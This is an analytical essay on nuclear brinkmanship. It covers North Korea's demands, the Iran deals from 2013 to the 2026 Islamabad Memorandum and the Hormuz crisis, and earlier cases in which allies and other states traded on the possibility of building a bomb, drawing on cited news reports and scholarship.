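In the 1990s North Korea asked for oil, reactors and cash, but it now asks first for a change in American policy. Jenny Town of the Stimson Center said that the question had become whether the United States would do what North Korea asks, rather than whether North Korea would come to the table (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump-Kim summit unlikely in near future amid N. Korean demands*, 2026).

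North Korea also needs American money less than it used to. In The Jerusalem Post's *Will Donald Trump be able to get North Korea back*, analysts saw little incentive for Kim to respond, since his ties with Russia and China are the best in years. According to the same article, the United States accused North Korea of having just stolen more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, which North Korea denies. If the accusation is true, that one theft brought in about 12 times the cost of the fuel oil it received from 1995 to 2002.

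China's position has also changed. In 1994 it hinted that it might not block sanctions. On 1 December 2026 Xi Jinping received Kim with a 21-gun salute for the first state visit by a North Korean leader since 1982. Neither country's state media mentioned the nuclear program, according to The Korea Times' *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026). Feng (2026), in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure*, notes that official summaries of all three meetings between Xi and Kim in the past 15 months omitted it. Analysts in AsiaOne's *Hosting Kim for first state visit, Xi urges deeper China-North Korea ties* (2026) thought Kim wanted to show Washington that he had Chinese backing before any new talks. Xi is expected to meet Trump later in December at the Group of 20 summit of large economies in Miami.

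### A freeze as each side would see it

To a critic, a freeze now would be the worst deal yet, because it would be at least the third payment for a halt at Yongbyon and the first that didn't ask for the bombs in return. Feng expects that a summit would require American acceptance of the arsenal. South Korea and Japan have both opposed giving up the demand for disarmament, although Lee's proposal puts it off. Leif-Eric Easley of Ewha Womans University in Seoul warns that a summit that dropped or postponed the demand would undermine deterrence. Other governments would learn less about building a program to sell, as Rosett feared in 2008, than about finishing the bomb quickly and negotiating afterwards. That lesson would attract states that want a weapon, but a state that only wants money would still have to consider what North Korea went through, including three decades of poverty and isolation.

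A defender of a freeze would argue that, with North Korea producing 10 to 20 weapons a year, a five-year freeze would prevent 50 to 100 more, against a present stock of 57. Litwak argued in 2018 that when zero is not available, 20 warheads are better than 100, and this still applies, though the numbers are now larger. Anthony Ruggiero, who handled North Korea policy in Trump's first White House and comes from the "maximum pressure" camp, reached a similar position. In The Korea Times' *Trump could discuss 'tacit' NK nuke acceptance with Kim in possible summit* (2026), he expects any talks to involve at least tacit acceptance of the weapons. In return, he wants verifiable limits on missiles and nuclear work, and North Korea's withdrawal from Russia's war in Ukraine.

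Even if the two sides agreed on all of that, they could still disagree about verification. Seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion and satellites can see a missile launch, so a ban on tests is easy to check and would make a good basis for payment. But it would let North Korea keep running the centrifuges that add 10 to 20 weapons a year. A halt to enrichment would matter far more, but it would require North Korea to list its sites and admit inspectors, which it refused to do in 2018, when it had fewer sites to hide.

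The form of the reward is also a problem. Lifting UN sanctions would work more like a lump sum than like installments, because China or Russia could veto their return in the Security Council. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions. Fuel, food and access to American trade can still be delivered in installments, as the oil was in 2007 and 2008, but North Korea wants them less than it used to.

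## Iran, 2013 to 2026: relief tied to inspection

When critics say that such payments invite extortion, governments often promise to pay only for results that inspectors have confirmed. They came closest to doing this with Iran. In 2015 the United States and its partners agreed to withhold the main sanctions relief until the IAEA had counted the centrifuges and weighed the uranium. They also set up a procedure, which no country could veto, for withdrawing part of that relief.

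### What Iran had to sell

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water reactor at Arak. Reactors of that type are well suited to making plutonium. Under pressure from Britain, France and Germany, Iran suspended enrichment the next year. In March 2005 it offered to run only about 3,000 centrifuges in the first phase of a deal, but the Europeans wanted it to run none. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006. The Security Council ordered it to stop, imposed sanctions when it refused, and tightened them until 2010. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was enriching some uranium to 20 percent.

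Little suggests that Iran started the program to get paid for ending it. American intelligence agencies concluded that it had a weapons program from the late 1990s until 2003, according to *Weighing Concerns and Assurances about a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*, a briefing book that Luers, Heintz and colleagues, including former American diplomats, wrote during the talks. Iran hid much of that work, and nobody was offering to pay it to stop. The expansion after 2006 looks more like bargaining, because Iran carried out much of it in front of inspectors while other governments were making offers.

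The expansion also led the United States and the European Union to restrict Iran's oil trade in 2012, and its crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013.

### Small payments, then a large one

In November 2013 Iran and six powers signed an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, diluted or converted its 20 percent stock, and gave inspectors daily access to Natanz and to Fordow, a second plant inside a mountain. In return, the six powers released about $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue in eight installments over six months. They held back two installments of $450 million each, releasing one when inspectors confirmed that Iran had finished half of the promised dilution and the other when it had finished all of it. The two sides kept extending the interim deal until the full deal replaced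 it. When the interim deal ended, the IAEA (2016) confirmed that Iran had not enriched above 5 percent at any declared plant since 20 January 2014.

The full deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on 14 July 2015. It runs to 159 pages with five annexes, according to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* (2022).

| | Before the talks | Under the deal | Duration of the limit |
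|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years |
| Enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment | 20 percent | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Fordow | Enriching | No uranium | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | Nearly built | Core removed, reactor redesigned | Redesign permanent |

American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

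Under the deal's annex, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sanctions relief would begin on "Implementation Day", at the same time as the IAEA verified Iran's main cuts. Iran therefore had to make the cuts first. It shipped about 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015 and filled the Arak core with concrete. By the time inspectors finished, it had eliminated 98 percent of its uranium stock and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The IAEA's *January 2016 Board Report* confirmed on 16 January that Iran had done what the deal required, and the United States and the European Union lifted or waived their nuclear sanctions the same day.

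Paying a state up front is risky because the state can cheat and keep the money. The United States and its partners accepted some of that risk with North Korea in 1994. Under the 2015 deal, if Iran had cheated before Implementation Day, it would have collected only the small interim payments. But the deal shifted the risk of default to Iran, which had to give up its uranium and then trust that the relief would last.

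Iran protected itself by keeping the means to restart enrichment. Most of the centrifuges it removed went into storage at Natanz under IAEA seal. So the deal amounted to dismantlement for the uranium and the reactor core, but only a freeze for much of the enrichment equipment.

Inspectors could confirm only what the deal required them to measure. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a weapon before the end of 2003, then closed its investigation without full answers. Israeli agents later stole an archive from that effort, and inspectors found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared. Even perfect inspection would not have removed the incentive to build a program in order to trade it for concessions, as the case of a program built to sell shows.

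### How sanctions could return

Russia or China could normally have vetoed any attempt to restore UN sanctions. Resolution 2231, which the UN Security Council adopted six days after the deal, prevented this by requiring a vote to keep the relief instead of a vote to end it. Any party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the relief in place. A single veto of that resolution would therefore end the relief.

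This clause, known as "snapback", made the UN relief more like a stream of payments than a lump sum. But it restored all the UN sanctions at once, and Iran had reserved the right to stop complying with the deal if sanctions returned, so the clause suited large breaches better than small ones. Luers and colleagues listed this problem among critics' worries as "salami tactics", or many small violations that never seem worth a crisis.

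### Did the deal reward blackmail?

A few weeks after the interim deal, Ephraim Sneh, a former Israeli deputy defense minister, argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *3 views on the Iran nuclear deal* that Iran was about to get what it wanted "thanks to nuclear blackmail". He listed what Iran had not agreed to stop, including building long-range missiles, financing Hezbollah and repressing its own people. These omissions are reasons to want a wider deal, but they don't show that the nuclear part was a payment for a threat.

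The Security Council's record supports the charge better. The Council had ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, yet the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* shows that the interim deal already envisaged "a mutually defined enrichment programme" in the final settlement. Ten years of defiance had also raised the number of centrifuges other governments would let Iran keep. In 2005, with no centrifuges enriching uranium, Iran had offered to accept a limit of about 3,000. In 2015, after building 19,000, it won acceptance of 5,060.

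Defenders reply that relief only returned what the sanctions had taken. In April 2015 Jack Lew, the US Treasury secretary, estimated that Iran had lost more than $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012. Critics said the deal would release $100 billion to $150 billion of frozen Iranian money, and the Treasury answered that Iran could use only about $50 billion to $55 billion of it. Iran had already earned this money, and getting it back did not make up for the lost sales. Iran's crude exports roughly doubled within a year of the relief, returning to about their 2011 level.

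That reply leaves out the enrichment program itself. The limits on it were due to expire after 10 to 15 years, leaving Iran with both its trade and an industry that the Council had once forbidden. Luers and colleagues accepted that the risk could grow over 15 to 20 years, because new leaders might expand the program and inspectors would find small diversions harder to notice. Iran may have thought that an accepted enrichment industry was worth $160 billion. So the deal gave little encouragement to a state that wanted to extort money, but rather more to one that wanted the ability to build a bomb and could afford the sanctions.

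### After the American withdrawal

Inspectors reported every quarter, and until 2018 they found Iran within the limits on enrichment. In May 2018 it held about 124 kilograms of enriched uranium. The deal allowed 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. Iran exceeded its heavy water limit twice in 2016, by less than a ton each time, and shipped the excess abroad.

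President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected to its expiry dates, Iran's missiles and Iran's conduct in the region, and by November he had restored all the American sanctions. Foreign companies left Iran because they could not risk losing access to American banks, even though their own governments still supported the deal. Iran's oil exports fell below half a million barrels a day in the following two years. Luers and colleagues had discussed enforcement in terms of how other countries would respond to an Iranian breach, but the deal first failed because the United States, which provided the most relief, stopped providing it.

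Iran kept to the limits for another year. From May 2019 it gradually exceeded them, announcing each step in advance and giving the Europeans 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking. By early 2020 it no longer accepted any limit on its centrifuges. In December 2020, after assassins killed its leading nuclear weapons scientist, parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent. In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz, Iran began enriching to 60 percent, a level with almost no civilian use.

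### A larger stock and no better price

About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent is enough for one bomb if enriched further. The table shows the IAEA's measurements of Iran's stock at that level alongside the state of bargaining.

| Date | Stock at 60 percent | Bombs' worth | Bargaining at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18 kg | Less than 1 | Talks on returning to the 2015 deal |
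| February 2023 | 88 kg | 2 | Talks had failed |
| August 2023 | 122 kg | Nearly 3 | Prisoner exchange under discussion |
| October 2024 | 182 kg | 4 | No talks |
| May 2025 | 409 kg | Nearly 10 | Talks with Trump's envoys |
| June 2025 | 441 kg | 10 | Eve of the Israeli attack |

There is good evidence that Iran increased its stock of enriched uranium partly to gain leverage. It acted openly, set deadlines and stated its demands, and parliament called its 2020 law the Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions. But Iran's two largest increases in enrichment followed an assassination and an act of sabotage, so they may have been retaliation. The deal's own terms also allowed some expansion, since the United States had stopped providing sanctions relief first. Returning to its earlier 20 percent enrichment would have been retaliation in kind. Going on to 60 percent increased the danger well beyond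 what Iran had traded away in 2015, which fits brinkmanship better than retaliation.

Iran did not get better terms than those it accepted in 2015. In 2019 France proposed a $15 billion credit line in return for Iran's full compliance, but Washington did not approve it. The 2021 and 2022 talks were about restoring the 2015 terms. Iran asked for more, including a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, which no American president could give. By 2025 Washington was demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, a worse offer for Iran than the 2015 deal.

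Iran may have received informal concessions over its nuclear program. In mid-2023 it cut its output of uranium enriched to 60 percent from about 9 kilograms a month to about 3 while it negotiated the release of five Americans. The United States then let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to Qatar, to be spent on food and medicine. American officials said the exchange had nothing to do with the nuclear program. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, Washington and Qatar blocked the money, and by the end of November Iran was again producing 9 kilograms a month. Critics also saw President Joe Biden's loose enforcement of oil sanctions as a hidden payment, since Iran's exports to China recovered to about 1.5 million barrels a day. But enforcement was already loose when Iran's uranium stock was small, so the stock's growth probably did not cause the loose enforcement.

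### The strikes of June 2025

According to Volpe, a state bargains best when it can make fissile material but has no bomb, and Iran had been in that position for four years. His theory does not account for a buyer that can attack instead. In the illustration used for North Korea, the buyer would pay up to 30 to stop a state that can make fissile material, and the seller would accept 10. If an air raid costing the buyer 12 would delay the bomb as long as a deal would, the buyer will not pay more than 12, and the room for a deal shrinks from 20 to 2. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, which made a raid far more costly.

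Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round of American talks with Iran, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all the enrichment plants that inspectors had visited, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and the IAEA was going to inspect it the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

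The strikes cut enrichment capacity more than the 2015 deal did, but they also ended the IAEA's counts of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency's last figure for uranium enriched to 60 percent is 440.9 kilograms. Its guidelines call for checking such material every month, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), and by mid-November 2026 inspectors had not seen it for 17 months.

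In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the snapback clause, less than two months before it would have expired. Russia and China objected but could not stop it, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September. The clause worked as intended, six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. By then American sanctions had done most of the damage, and the restored UN measures added little. Iran responded by abandoning an arrangement it had made with the IAEA earlier in September to let inspectors return.

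### The Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Iran were negotiating again when American and Israeli aircraft attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About 20 percent of the world's crude oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through it, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Iran at odds over talks as Hormuz standoff persists* (2026). A ceasefire began on 8 April. When talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports.

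The strait gave Iran a kind of leverage that its uranium could not, because Iran can adjust how much harm it does there. Schwarz and Sonin found that a bomb lacks this flexibility. Iran can let five ships through a day or fifty, and change the number within a week. Mines, drones and small missiles cost far less than a centrifuge plant, and every shipping company can see the results, so a payer needs no inspectors to check them.

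But closing the Strait of Hormuz also costs Iran money, because it exports most of its own oil through it. Iran can ship its uranium abroad, but it will always have a coastline on the strait, so no payment can permanently remove its ability to threaten passage. A government that pays for open passage is like the victim in Schwarz and Sonin's model, who keeps the peace only by continuing to pay.

Iran closed the strait after its enemies attacked, and it would probably have done so even with no prospect of being paid to reopen it. Once the strait was closed, though, Iran could bargain over reopening it.

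### What the 2026 memorandum paid for

In mid-June 2026 the presidents of the two countries signed the Islamabad Memorandum, which was meant to end the war and open 60 days of talks on a final deal. The table follows the text in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026).

| When | Iran | United States |
|---|---|---|
| On signing | Starts letting ships through free of charge; keeps its nuclear program as it is | Starts lifting its blockade; waives sanctions on Iranian oil exports; imposes no new sanctions |
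| Within 30 days | Clears mines and restores traffic | Ends the blockade |
| During the 60 days of talks | Negotiates over its uranium and enrichment | Agrees on how to release frozen Iranian funds |
| Under a final deal | At minimum, dilutes its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision | Ends all sanctions on an agreed schedule; arranges, with regional partners, a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion; withdraws nearby forces |

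Almost everything the United States had to do immediately was in exchange for reopening the strait. Nuclear talks were to start only once both sides had begun to carry out the ceasefire, the reopening, the end of the blockade, the oil waivers and the release of funds. The 2015 deal had required verified nuclear cuts before relief. Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026) pointed out that stopping an Iranian bomb was a main reason Trump had given for the war, and that the agreement left little time to negotiate the nuclear issue.

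Lifting one blockade in return for lifting another was not a payment, because it would have put both countries roughly back where they were in February. The oil waivers and the frozen funds would have given Iran more than that, because those American sanctions were older than the war. The United States would have regained the open strait it had the day before the attack, and Iran would have been able to sell oil more easily than it could then. But the war had killed Iran's leader and many of its commanders, so Iran was far worse off overall, and few governments would want to copy it.

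Mark Dubowitz of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the arrangement "protection money". He estimated that Iran could sell 2 million barrels of oil a day at $75, or about $25 billion over five months, and might also recover $100 billion of frozen assets. Walker (2026), in *Experts, Former Trump Officials Slam US-Iran Agreement*, reported his figures and the administration's reply that either side could walk away and that major relief depended on Iran's nuclear commitments. The reply is fair for the $300 billion plan and the permanent end of sanctions, which both required a final deal, but it doesn't cover the oil waivers, which were due on signing. However, Dubowitz's $25 billion is gross revenue, and Iran was already selling oil to China before the war.

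It is uncertain how much of the frozen money was due early. American officials read the text aloud to reporters, and Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) warned that its transcript might have the punctuation wrong. In that version, the United States makes the funds fully available "upon the implementation" of the memorandum. Iran Watch's version has an earlier full stop, which means the two sides only start agreeing on procedures for the release upon implementation. Iran would get a lump sum before the nuclear talks finish under Axios' version, but only a promise to discuss one under Iran Watch's.

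The memorandum also limited free passage to 60 days. It left the strait's "future administration and maritime services" to talks between Iran and Oman, which could have led to regular fees. A permanent toll would come closer to tribute than anything in the 2015 deal, since Iran would be collecting money for not blocking a waterway that ships had used for free.

### The nuclear promises

Under the memorandum, Iran promised to leave its nuclear program as it was until a final deal. Nobody could check this, because inspectors had not entered the bombed sites for a year and the memorandum did not require Iran to readmit them during the talks. An unspecified "executive mechanism" would monitor compliance. During the talks, the United States was therefore accepting the freeze on trust, which it had not done in the 2013 interim deal.

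Under a final deal, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium at its own sites under IAEA supervision, mixing it with natural or weakly enriched uranium. American officials stressed that this was a minimum and that they had agreed to waive sanctions rather than end them permanently, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 percent takes only about 2 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent from natural uranium, while starting from 3.67 percent takes about a third. Dilution to 3.67 percent, the 2015 level, would therefore multiply the remaining work by roughly 15.

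Mixing the 440.9 kilograms at 60 percent with natural uranium would also leave Iran with nearly 9 tons at 3.67 percent, more than 40 times what the 2015 deal allowed it to hold. In 2015 the surplus went to Russia, but now it would stay in Iran. Most of the centrifuges that could enrich it again are wrecked, so it might still be safe for some years, provided that the undiscovered plant at Isfahan is not working.

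David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, objected to the wording of Iran's basic pledge. In the draft he saw, Iran pledged only never to "produce" nuclear weapons, which he thought left it free to develop parts of one or buy one. In the signed text, Iran promises not to "procure or develop" them, which closes part of that gap. The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015) shows that Iran's earlier pledge was broader, as it promised never to "seek, develop or acquire" a weapon.

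The memorandum therefore mainly rewarded an end to the blockade of the strait and offered a much larger reward later for nuclear restraint. That later stage, in which inspectors would confirm the dilution, resembled the 2015 model, but the two sides never reached it.

### Since the ceasefire collapsed

Fighting resumed on 8 July, three weeks after the signing. Each side accused the other of breaking the agreement, and Iran closed the strait again. At the rate Dubowitz assumed, Iran could have sold at most about $3 billion of oil in those three weeks. In August Trump canceled a planned round of strikes and spoke of a last chance for a deal, while Iran denied that it was negotiating with Washington. The 60-day period ended on 17 August without a final deal.

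By September Iran was linking the reopening of the strait to American acceptance of its demands, according to The National's *Iran dismisses US talks as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens* (2026). Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then met Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner for three hours in New York. Iran afterwards denied having dropped its preconditions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran holds to conditions after talks with US envoys*. Sources close to the talks described a phased plan in which Iran would reopen the strait and Washington would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). By 2 November, days of further talks through Qatar had changed some proposals but brought no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026).

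Iran has not increased its demands, although its second offer to reopen the strait looks like a repeat demand. On 5 December Araghchi said that Iran's demands were those in the June memorandum, which he called an "available basis" for talks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The United States has also resumed its own blockade, so both governments have restrictions to lift.

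Iran now withholds inspections as well. In November it told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. At the agency's board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its program, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential.

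Iran's reluctance may be a bargaining position, but it also has a practical basis. North Korea refused to list its nuclear sites in 2018, perhaps because it feared they would be bombed. Iran did declare its sites and admit inspectors, and the United States and Israel bombed them. Any payer that ties a reward to inspection now has to persuade a government that has seen this to reveal its program.

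Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated that Iran would not send its enriched uranium to another country under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* on 11 November. His position still allows dilution inside Iran, the minimum in the June text.

The commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said in early December that only five or six ships a day were passing through the strait, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war. His figures imply a fall of about 95 percent, though he has reason to exaggerate his control. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported on 7 December that the talks remained stalled, the two countries were still exchanging strikes, and the American blockade was in force.

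## Other states that traded on a possible bomb

In June 1994, four months before the Agreed Framework, The Economist warned that rewarding North Korea could start "a rush of other might-be nuclear powers" wanting rewards of their own. Engelhardt (1996), in *Rewarding Nonproliferation*, replied that the United States had set the precedent 20 years earlier by rewarding South Korea. According to Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, American intelligence agencies in 1975 reviewed attempts by Australia, Italy, Japan, South Korea and West Germany to win concessions by hinting that they might build a bomb. The CIA expected such attempts to become more common.

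The tactic therefore predates North Korea's 1994 deal, but the deal could still have made it more attractive. Whether it did depends on how much states gained from the tactic before 1994 and how much they have gained since.

### Allies in the 1960s

*Playing With Proliferation* (Volpe 2024) gives several reasons Washington worried about allies getting the bomb. A nuclear-armed ally might drag the United States into a war. It might feel forced to fire a small, vulnerable arsenal before an enemy destroyed it. Its neighbors might want bombs too.

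In 1963 West German companies were building plants to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The companies wanted to make money, but American officials saw that the plants would soon yield enough plutonium for a small arsenal. The West German government asked for a share in the control of NATO's nuclear weapons. Washington refused, but gave West Germany a permanent seat on NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, where members share information and coordinate nuclear plans. The plants help to explain why Washington offered anything. Washington also wanted a nonproliferation treaty with the Soviet Union, which would never have accepted German control of nuclear weapons, so the seat was a small concession.

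By 1965 American officials thought Japan was unlikely to build a bomb soon, but they worried that it might reconsider if the alliance weakened or China became more dangerous. Japanese leaders encouraged that worry by hinting that they wanted to keep the option open, and Prime Minister Eisaku Sato privately linked the issue to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since 1945. Japan joined the NPT after Washington had agreed to return the island and strengthen its defense commitments. The hints probably helped, but the United States had strong reasons to return Okinawa regardless of Japan's nuclear potential. Okinawans were protesting against American rule, either country could end the security treaty from 1970 onward, and the United States kept its bases on the island.

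Neither country had built its plants to trade them away, and neither had to close any. Each bargained mainly by delaying its signing of a treaty, so Washington was paying for a promise rather than the end of a program.

### South Korea refused, then reassured

In 1970 the United States began to cut its troops in South Korea from 70,000 to 44,000. At about the same time President Park Chung Hee apparently ordered secret research on a bomb. When Washington found out, in 1974 or 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Park that all American troops would leave if the work continued, and Park stopped it. Later in 1975 France announced it would sell South Korea a plant to separate plutonium. The NPT allows such plants, but the Ford administration threatened to withhold loans for South Korea's power reactors and said the sale would put the alliance at risk. The administration also got Canada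 to delay the sale of a reactor. South Korea canceled the French order in early 1976.

Volpe counts this as a failed attempt. Park could not yet make fissile material, so Washington could simply stop him from buying the equipment.

Engelhardt reaches a different conclusion because he covers two more years. In March 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea by 1982. South Korean officials hinted strongly that they would then build a bomb, and in August the government announced plans to build a separation plant without foreign help. It dropped the plans when Carter abandoned the withdrawal.

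Carter had other reasons to change his mind. Hawks in Washington attacked the withdrawal, and the CIA sharply raised its estimate of the number of North Korean troops. Engelhardt still thinks the reversal was almost inevitable, because a threat to remove troops can't restrain an ally that is about to lose them anyway. Carter had used his main punishment before South Korea did anything to deserve it. Engelhardt also says the nuclear threat sped up deliveries of advanced American weapons, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the United States had authorized $1.5 billion to modernize South Korea's forces well before it discovered the bomb project.

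He suggests that this success may have encouraged North Korea. The dates are consistent with this, because North Korea started its two larger reactors in 1984 and 1989. But he gives no evidence that it influenced anyone in Pyongyang, and he notes that the American quarrel with South Korea was much less public than the later one with the North.

### Which threats worked

*Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015) includes a case only if the state tied a clear demand to the future of its nuclear program and had working technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. The first condition excluded Iraq, which wanted a bomb to shield its conventional attacks and never offered to trade it, as well as Argentina and Brazil, which issued no threats linked to their programs. Seven states met both conditions. Most of the plant dates in the table are Volpe's, and the last two columns draw on a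 wider range of sources.

| State | Earliest ability to make fissile material | What it received | Other reasons to give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Small separation plant by 1966 | Permanent seat on the Nuclear Planning Group, 1966 | NATO wanted its larger members involved |
| West Germany | Enrichment in 1969, pilot separation plant in 1971 | The same, 1966 | A treaty with Moscow |
| Japan | Separation experiments in the 1960s | Return of Okinawa, agreed in 1969 | Protests; the security treaty |
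| Pakistan | Enrichment in 1978 | American aid package of $3.2 billion, 1981 | Soviet war in Afghanistan |
| North Korea | Separation plant by 1991 | Oil and a promise of reactors, 1994 | Fear of a Korean war |
| Libya | A few centrifuges in 2000 | End of American sanctions, 2004 to 2006 | Compensation for the Lockerbie bombing |
| Iran | Enrichment in 2006 | Sanctions relief, 2016 | Fear of another war in the region |

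The allied cases fit only loosely with Volpe's view that a state bargains best once it can make fissile material. West Germany received its seat three years before it could enrich uranium, and Japan won back Okinawa with little more than laboratory work and plans. For these allies, the prospect of a plant seems to have been enough. In Pakistan's case, Washington cared more about having a base for the war in Afghanistan than about restraint, so it kept sending aid while Pakistan built a bomb.

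The selection rules exclude South Korea's 1975 attempt from the seven cases because the country had no plant, so the comparison cannot show that states without plants fail more often. Volpe discusses that attempt separately, and it supports his argument, but Carter's reversal two years later is evidence against it. The comparison may also miss leaders whose private threats were ignored and left no record.

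Volpe's later book, *Leveraging Latency*, examines Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, according to New Books Network. He writes that such successes stand out against a longer record of failure, in which many leaders won nothing and provoked damaging reactions. If so, a state considering the same tactic would put its chance of payment well below the 78 percent at which building a program to sell broke even in the earlier example, provided it knew the whole record. A state that knew only the famous deals might overlook the failures and rate its chance higher.

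### South Korea since 2023

In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said that South Korea might need its own nuclear weapons against the North, though he would rely on American protection "for now". In April he and President Joe Biden issued the Washington Declaration. Biden promised to strengthen American forces' posture against North Korea and to set up a Nuclear Consultative Group for regular talks between the two governments on nuclear weapons. Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT. *Limited Leverage* (Panda and Volpe, 2024) describes this as an exchange of assurances that followed a thinly veiled threat.

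The timing makes South Korea one of the clearest cases of a threat earning a concession, but the concession was modest, and some people in Seoul called it a consolation prize. Volpe attributes the small concession to South Korea's agreements with the United States, which had limited it to small experiments in enrichment and separation. South Korea had advanced reactors and missiles that could carry a warhead, but no plant to make the material for one.

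Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung, won far more while saying less about bombs. According to AFP's *What we know about S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine plans* (2025), President Trump approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines at a summit in October 2025. In a joint statement that November, the United States also supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and plutonium separation. South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and Washington cut its tariffs on South Korean goods.

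Lee argued for the submarines as a way to track North Korean and Chinese ones. Al Majalla's *Growing insecurity has states eyeing their own nukes* describes him as more cautious than Yoon, even though 76.2 percent of South Koreans wanted their own nuclear weapons in an April 2025 poll. American officials will have known about the poll, and it may have made them more generous, but the two sides openly bargained over investment and trade. Talk of a bomb may even hurt South Korea's position. In *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*, the journalist Lee (2026) reports that Eliot Kang, a former American assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, warned in June 2026 that such talk could complicate the submarine negotiations.

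The concessions remain mostly promises. Formal negotiations to carry them out began only on 2 June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). South Korea's defense procurement agency approved a plan in November to start the submarine project in 2027 and deploy the first boat in the late 2030s, but the country still has no agreement on the fuel. The two countries have held one vice-ministerial consultation, and a former chief of staff of the US National Security Council said that the commitments "seemed to have stalled" (Bahk, 2026, *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*). The Democrats, who have just won control of both houses of Congress, include many advocates of nonproliferation.

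If South Korea gets an enrichment plant, it will enter the range where Volpe thinks threats work best. Strong public support for a bomb would then make a threat more believable but also make a promise of restraint harder to keep.

### Saudi Arabia

In 2015, as Washington was finishing its deal with Iran, Saudi Arabia promised to match Iran's enrichment in order to press for a defense treaty and conventional weapons, according to Volpe. In September 2023, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News that if Iran got a bomb, his country would have to get one too. At the time, Saudi Arabia was still working to start a research reactor.

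Volpe did not find this Saudi threat credible in 2024, because the kingdom could lose its foreign suppliers and come into conflict with Iran and perhaps Israel if it acted on it. In 2025, Saudi Arabia gained another possible source of nuclear protection when it signed a mutual defense pact with Pakistan. Pakistan's defense minister then said that his country's nuclear program "will be made available" to Saudi Arabia if needed, according to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*.

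On 22 July 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, and his Saudi counterpart signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes it as the basis of a "multi-billion-dollar partnership". The agreement bars military use and requires American consent before Saudi Arabia separates plutonium. According to FDD (2026), the think tank that Mark Dubowitz heads, a two-year joint study will then consider enriching uranium up to 5 percent on Saudi soil, and a further study will consider fuel enriched to as much as 20 percent.

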